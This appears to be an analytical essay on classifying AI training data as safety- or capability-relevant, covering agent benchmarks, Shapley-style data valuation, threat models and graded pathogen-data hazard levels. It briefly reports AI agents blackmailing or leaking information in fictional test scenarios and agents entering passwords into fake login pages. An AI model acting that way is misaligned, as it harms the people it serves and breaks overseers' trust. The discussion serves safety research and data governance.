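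Later work on AI agents, which act through software tools, has not found a stable relationship between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, into a measure of knowledge. Among 20 models, this measure correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. Among 21 models, it correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With about 40 models, those two correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, though the changes could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety.

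Scoring rules can also mix safety with capability. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the agent study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score. It was also the worst at recognizing harmless records of agents' actions, clearing only 4% of them. Its good AgentHarm score may reflect caution, incompetence or both.

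### Examples that improve both

Zhao and colleagues reject the split and treat safety as a capability. They argue that helping someone recover an account requires knowing how authentication works and checking that the rightful owner stays in control. The same knowledge helps a model notice when a request would give a stranger access to the account. Their training documents therefore use the same format for mathematics problems and harmful requests, with fields for the goal, the relevant knowledge, the consequences and the best way to respond.

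Training Qwen3-8B on about 200 million tokens of this material cut its compliance with harmful requests from 25.4% to 4.9% and raised its average score on general tests from 70.3% to 77.1%. The smaller models gained more. One training stage can therefore improve both safety and general ability, but the safety examples may not have made the models more capable. The material also included general tasks, which could account for most of the rise in test scores because the models had not yet learned to follow instructions.

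Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, provide a better test because they varied the mixture of examples. They trained an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. They first generated ordinary tasks, then added a hazard to some of them, such as a fake login page, without changing what the user wanted. For these risk tasks, the score is a product:

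score = task completion × safety

Safety is 1 if the agent never triggers the hazard and 0 otherwise. An agent scores 0 overall if it types a password into the fake page, even if it finishes the job, or if it gives up without completing any of the job. To score 1, it has to find the real site and finish the job there. The team kept 460 recordings of agents that did both, and added 2,199 recordings of ordinary tasks and 81 refusals.

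The table shows the results of training on different mixtures for the same number of steps. Attack avoidance is the share of test cases in which the agent did not complete something harmful.

| Training data | Task success | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and risk tasks | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
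| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The mixture with risk tasks but no refusals had the highest task success in the table. A researcher who labeled the risk tasks "safety data" and left them out of a capability study would have discarded useful examples. The refusals are closer to traditional safety data, since they account for nearly all of the attack avoidance, but adding more of them reduced task success. However, the avoidance test does not distinguish a careful agent from one that refused or failed, so it may understate the value of the risk tasks, which teach agents to continue safely.

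### Two scores instead of one label

One defense of the distinction is that a training example can be relevant to both safety and capability, as long as researchers can measure the two separately. Each example could have two scores, one for its effect on a dangerous ability or behavior and one for its effect on useful abilities. The risk tasks would score well on both.

Ren and colleagues show how much this can help with an example from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, then

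Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second mostly reflects accuracy. Lower is better for both. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence. Its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time but reports only 70% confidence, so its score is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Model B has the better Brier score despite its worse calibration. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on the first part alone correlated at only 0.20.

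Developers with two scores still have to decide what to do when the scores conflict. After the training in the table, Kang and colleagues trained their agent further on ordinary tasks. Task success rose by 4.45 points and attack avoidance fell by 2 points. Their combined score, a harmonic mean that weights both equally, improved from 56.8 to 58.8. A developer who considers one point of attack avoidance worth more than about 2.2 points of task success would have preferred the earlier version. Developers who filter training data have to make the same kind of judgment when they decide whether to keep or remove each document. Separate scores at least let other people see the trade-off and disagree with it.

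### Does relevance belong to the single example?

Even a pair of scores assumes that each example has an effect of its own. Two simple cases show why this can fail.

Suppose a dangerous procedure is split between documents A and B, and each is useless without the other. In a second case, A and B are identical copies of the whole procedure. The danger is 1 if a model trained on the documents can give the procedure and 0 if it can't.

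| Documents in the training data | Danger if they are halves | Danger if they are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The obvious way to measure a document's effect is leave-one-out, which means removing the document, retraining the model and seeing what changes. Influence functions try to estimate something similar without retraining. If documents A and B are dangerous only together, removing either one lowers the danger from 1 to 0. Each gets full credit, and the credits add up to 2 although the total danger is only 1. If A and B are copies and either is enough to create the danger, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there. Both then get a credit of 0, although the total danger is still 1.

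Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a fairer division based on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It was invented to divide a reward among players who earned it together. For training data, it averages the effect of adding a document to every possible selection of the others:

credit of A = (1/n) · sum over all sets S without A of [V(S with A) − V(S)] / N(S)

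Here n is the number of documents, V(S) is the danger of a model trained on the set S, and N(S) is the number of sets of the same size as S that also leave out A. With two documents, S is either empty or contains only B, and N(S) is 1 each time:

- halves: ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½
- copies: ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½

B gets the same credit by symmetry, so the credits now add up to 1 in both cases. We can also calculate them by adding the documents in random order and giving all the credit to the one that raises the danger. This is always the second document if they are halves and the first if they are copies. Each document is equally likely to come first or second, so its average credit is 1/2.

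This divides credit fairly, but it doesn't show the developer whether removing one document is enough. Each document scores ½ whether the two are halves or copies, yet removing one is enough if they are halves and achieves nothing if they are copies.

More copies make this worse. With 1,000 copies of the procedure, each gets a credit of 0.001, so a filter that removes documents with a credit above 0.01 would keep all of them, and the model would learn the procedure. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) criticizes the equal division between copies on different grounds: people who duplicate someone else's data would collect part of the payment for it. It proposes a version that accounts for which data came from which.

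### What the Shapley value still assumes

Ghorbani and Zou state that the values they calculate for training data depend on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data. In one experiment, they calculated how much patient data from 22 British health centers contributed to predicting three kinds of cancer. The Nottingham data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, meaning that it made the predictions worse. They suspect that the Nottingham patients differed from the general population, because age, normally the best predictor, did not distinguish patients with colon cancer from healthy people there. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) also warns that a value calculated in one dataset may not make sense in another.

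The choice of the Shapley value is also open to question. It is the only method that meets a certain set of conditions, including that documents with the same effect get the same credit and that the credits add up to the total. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) points out that it belongs to a larger family of methods and that it is unclear which to use. The Banzhaf value, from the same family, weights every selection of the other documents equally. It gives the same credits as the Shapley value for two copies, but for three copies it gives each document ¼ instead of ⅓, so the credits add up to only ¾. This may not matter to a developer who only needs a ranking.

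An exact calculation is impossible for any real corpus, because even 50 documents give more than a quadrillion possible training sets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from a sample of random orders, and stop adding documents once further additions make little difference. This still requires training many models, which would be far too expensive for pretraining a large model.

Ordinary topic labels handle some of these cases better. A classifier that reads the text will give all 1,000 copies the same label, so it removes all of them or none. It also has two chances to catch a procedure split between two documents, since removing either one is enough. It fails when neither half looks hazardous. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can combine scattered information into general knowledge, so such cases are possible, but nobody has shown how common they are in real training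 data.

A developer could therefore still filter by topic without assuming that each document has a relevance of its own. The developer would instead make a claim about a group of documents and test it by training a model without that group. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filters this way, without needing to know how much any one virology paper contributed.

### Does it matter who uses the model?

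Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that questions about misuse usually can't be answered without knowing the context in which people will use a model. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask a colleague to look at a document. The malicious content is behind the link, where the model doesn't have access to it, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

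They give two more examples. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly need help with ordinary laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to stop them. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. In both cases, the attacker leaves out the information that would reveal the harm.

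The essay is about models, but its argument applies even more strongly to training data. A model at least has the user's request as context, while a classifier that labels documents before training has no information about the eventual users. Deleting every phishing email from a corpus would probably achieve little, because a model can learn to write convincing ones from ordinary office correspondence.

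Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included nonconsensual intimate images, then corrected this in a footnote. A model has no way to check whether the person pictured consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They still think a complete refusal is worthwhile, because people lose much less than they would if models refused to write emails.

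That correction weakens the argument against labeling. If harm depends on the user, any rule that ignores the user will sometimes be wrong, but it can still be a good rule if its mistakes do little harm. A filter that removes detailed protocols for growing dangerous viruses mostly inconveniences a few virologists, who have other sources, while one that removes business emails would make the model worse for nearly everyone.

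Cullen (2024) similarly argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers, who face the same question, assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of large language models, by contrast, typically looks at dangers not tied to one application, such as a model explaining how to make bombs.

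### Naming the user

Another reply is to specify the attacker's skills and resources in advance, as part of the threat model. A labeler can then ask whether a document would help a person with some college biology and no laboratory experience grow a particular virus, which is much easier to answer than whether the document is dangerous. Companies already reason this way. According to Bengio and colleagues, several added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

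The same document can get opposite labels under different threat models. A detailed guide to fixing failed cell cultures could help a novice a great deal but an expert hardly at all. A technical paper on how mutations let a virus escape immunity might be useless to the novice but valuable to a government laboratory. A developer who worries about both users has to combine the labels. Any developer who doesn't specify a user has probably assumed one without noticing.

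Access rules go further by restricting who can use a tool or dataset. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to the risk of the tool and the legitimacy of the user. For hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure research environments where approved scientists run their programs on the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already does this for health records. Under such rules, the same dataset can be available to a vaccine laboratory and closed to an anonymous customer, so nobody has to classify it as hazardous or safe for all users.

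Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy the model, turn off external safeguards and train it further, and the developer can't recall it. Casper and colleagues report that the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss had more than 3 million downloads a month. The developer of such a model has to choose its training data with the most dangerous likely user in mind. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and suspend accounts, so it could reasonably label some of the same documents differently.

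### Is there a non-arbitrary threshold?

Documents about pathogens could be arranged in a row from a children's book about germs to a complete protocol for producing a dangerous virus, each with slightly more usable detail than the one before it. No single step seems to turn a harmless document into a hazardous one, so any threshold looks arbitrary.

Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, yet removing grains one after another eventually leaves no heap. The paradox shows that "heap" has no obvious border. Still, the protocol is more hazardous than the children's book, just as a truckload of sand is a better example of a heap than a single grain.

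One philosophical approach, supervaluationism, has a practical use here. It counts a vague statement as true if it is true wherever a reasonable person might draw the line, and as false if it is false wherever they might draw it. Everything else is borderline. O'Brien and colleagues tried two thresholds on the data for the last part of pretraining, and their results divide the documents in this way:

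- removed at both thresholds: 2.0%
- kept at both thresholds: 95.0%
- removed only at the stricter one: 2.9%

The choice of threshold made no difference to 97% of the documents. But the borderline documents outnumbered those that both filters removed, so choosing the stricter threshold more than doubled the amount of deleted text. The range of reasonable thresholds also has no sharp limits, and accepting an even stricter one would add more borderline cases.

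### When mistakes at the border matter

If hazard increases gradually along the row of documents, mistakes near the line should matter little. A sensible place for the line is where the expected harm from keeping a document equals its expected usefulness. A document just above the line is expected to do only slightly more harm than good, so keeping it by mistake does little net harm. Keeping the full protocol could be catastrophic, but any reasonable line would exclude it. The voting age works in a similar way. A person's judgment doesn't change overnight at 18, but a fixed age somewhere around there is better than none.

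This reasoning fails in several situations. Many small mistakes can add up when the borderline group is large. Two borderline documents can each look nearly harmless but be harmful together because each contains half of the same procedure. The mistakes may mostly harm one group of people, as can happen when filters remove text written in dialects or medical writing about minorities. And a person who wants a model to learn something dangerous can write documents that stay just below the threshold.

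The result of comparing two unlearning methods may also depend entirely on borderline material, because both methods will probably remove the clearly hazardous knowledge and keep the clearly harmless knowledge. RMU, for example, appeared more or less precise depending on whether introductory virology counted as knowledge to keep, even though such material is clearly not instructions for making a weapon. Reporting the result under several thresholds is more informative in such a comparison than defending one of them.

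### Grades of hazard

Graded labels are another response to vague borders. The five levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data run from 0 to 4, and each describes what an AI system could learn from the data:

| Level | What an AI system could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered by the other levels |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi |
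| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread between species, survive outdoors or avoid detection |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, virulent, or resistant to immunity and treatment |
| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping immunity than known natural strains |

Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers have endorsed handling a narrow part of the remaining data somewhat like sensitive health records.

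A five-level scale has four borders instead of one, and all four are vague. The definitions refer to data "reasonably anticipated" to teach something and to virus families "likely" to infect humans, and experts will disagree about both. But a mistake usually moves a dataset by only one level. If the restrictions also increase in small steps, a misplaced dataset will be somewhat too easy or too hard to obtain, whereas a single border would leave it completely open or completely closed.

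The levels also depend on the assumption that an AI system learns abilities closely related to the content of its data. Some evidence supports this. When some of the same researchers trained the genome model Evo 2 on the human viruses that its developers had left out, it became better at predicting which variants of the coronavirus escape immunity. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone. The proposal puts plain sequences at level 1 and sequences with laboratory measurements of their effects at higher levels. If models can predict those effects from enough plain sequences, the levels will need revision. The researchers present the levels as hypotheses and call for experiments that add or remove each kind of data.

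More grades do not necessarily make labels more accurate. The classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF separated safe answers from unsafe ones well but missed more than a third of the severe cases. Grades also only postpone some decisions. A data archive can offer five kinds of access, but a developer training a single model for the public must still include or exclude each dataset, unless it trains separate modules that it can switch off for some users.

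### What a label can still claim

Despite these objections, researchers can still make the more modest claim that a group of documents is hazardous relative to a stated harm, model, corpus and test. The description of the harm includes who might cause it and how. This claim no longer treats hazard as a fixed property of a document, but researchers can check it by training the model with and without those documents.

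The main result of O'Brien and colleagues fits this form. The harm is that a model might supply knowledge useful for biological weapons, and the claim is that filtering their corpus with a list of terms lowered their models' scores on the WMDP questions. The claim can be true even if the removed documents have other uses and some of them are harmless.

Anyone reusing the label has to check which conditions have changed. A larger model may learn the same material from fewer documents, or infer it from ordinary biology texts. A corpus in another language may contain hazardous documents that the English terms miss. The label may still work, but it needs to be tested under the new conditions.

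Bull's review of live vaccines can therefore have more than one label without contradiction. It is probably harmless for a general language model trained on the web when the threat model concerns novices, since it contains no instructions and its effect on any test would be too small to detect. It might reasonably count as hazardous for a model fine-tuned on a few dozen papers about how weakened viruses regain their strength, when the threat model concerns a skilled laboratory.
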